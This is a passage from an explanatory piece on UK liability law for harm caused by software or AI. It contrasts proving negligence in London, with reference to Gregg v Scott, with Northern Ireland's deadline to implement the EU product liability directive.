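If Daniel lived in London, he might therefore have to sue for negligence and prove that the company was careless. He would also have to show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the damage, without the help of a special presumption for technically difficult cases. The 38 percent figure would not be enough, because in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) the House of Lords rejected a claim by a cancer patient whose late diagnosis had reduced his chance of a cure but who would probably not have been cured anyway.

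The Law Commission of England and Wales is reviewing the 1987 act, including how it should apply to software and AI. Northern Ireland can't wait for the outcome, because it must implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Daniel could then sue over the same app in Belfast without proving carelessness, which he might have to prove in London.
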